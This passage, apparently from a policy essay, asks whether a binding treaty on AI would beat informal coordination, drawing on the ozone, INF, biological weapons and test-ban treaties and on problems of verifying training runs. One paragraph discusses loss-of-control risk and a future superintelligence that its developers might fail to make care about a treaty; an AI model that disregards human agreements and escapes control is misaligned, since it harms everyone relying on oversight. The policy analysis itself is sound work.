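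Several features made this possible. Parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the protocol, which made staying out expensive, and richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Parties can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that binds all parties, without new ratifications. Scientists can check the results by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, and later traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

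However, the 1985 convention was already a treaty, even though it contained no limits. The ozone case shows that a vague treaty can lead to a strict one, but not that leaders' declarations will lead to a treaty. Ozone also differs from AI. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and a government that gave up the chemicals did not fear that a rival would use them to dominate it. Scientists in other countries could also detect secret emissions of the chemicals by measuring the atmosphere, which would not reveal a secret training run.

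#### Arms treaties that parties broke or left

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and watched the destruction of a whole class of missiles by 1991. An informal promise probably could not have achieved this. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's commission did not settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in August 2019 after giving six months' notice. The United States also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles.

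The treaty was legally binding, but it still ended once one party believed the other was cheating and a third country was gaining an advantage. It had kept these missiles out of Europe for many years, so its end doesn't make it a failure. That success would be harder to repeat with AI. Inspectors can watch a crew cut up a missile, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted the last copy of a model. Private companies also own most frontier models, whereas the two governments owned the missiles.

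The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a treaty without inspections can fail. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1975 and went on to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. As in biology, the same AI laboratory can do both harmless and forbidden work. But a large training run still needs far more equipment than a biological weapon, so it should be easier to find as long as that remains true.

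### What the answer depends on

How much a treaty would help depends partly on whether anyone can check compliance. SALT II could work informally because satellites could count missile silos. If a promise is impossible to check, as with biological weapons in the 1970s, making it binding adds little. A treaty helps most when checking is possible but inspectors have to enter a site to do it, as they would to monitor what a known data centre computes. Governments can arrange inspections without a treaty, as Iran did in 2015, but a treaty gives inspectors a firmer right to return when relations get worse.

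A treaty would probably do better than informal coordination at limiting large training runs, if its parties could find hidden chips. It would add much less to an incident channel or joint research on testing, because governments have little to gain by cheating on these, though they can stop them at any time.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, accepts that any treaty on superintelligence would be vulnerable to cheating, because the potential advantage is "tremendous". He proposes a public agreement to punish a cheat by more than it gained. Other governments might be unable to punish a state with a decisive lead, but Manheim answers that a future superintelligence would know from the agreement what remedy people had wanted. That could work only if the superintelligence cared about the agreement, and its developers might fail to ensure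 that it did.

The case for a treaty also depends on whether the United States and China would join. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. The events of September 2026 count against this, at least for now. Two of the most powerful people in the industry described the danger to the Security Council in person, and the American government still rejected new global structures. A different president might be more willing, but would still need the approval of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48.

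Other countries could go ahead alone, as many did with the 1997 landmine ban, which the United States, China and Russia have never joined. A similar AI treaty might commit its members to keep untested models off their markets. That could change what developers sell in those countries, but not what they train at home. Taiwan is a further difficulty, because it makes most advanced AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements, under which the IAEA inspects its facilities although Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

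The last key question is whether negotiators can keep up with progress in AI. According to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. In a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could therefore produce what once took 10²⁴. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated START, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, on and off for nine years. Over nine years at this rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of almost 20,000.

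Treaties don't always take that long. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the treaty took effect that October. They had failed for years to agree on a complete ban, and succeeded when they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI treaty might also come quickly if it covered only the largest training runs.

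A treaty's limits would have to change almost as fast as the technology. The draft treaty lets the head of the technical body tighten them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would both have to agree, as they must in their informal talks.
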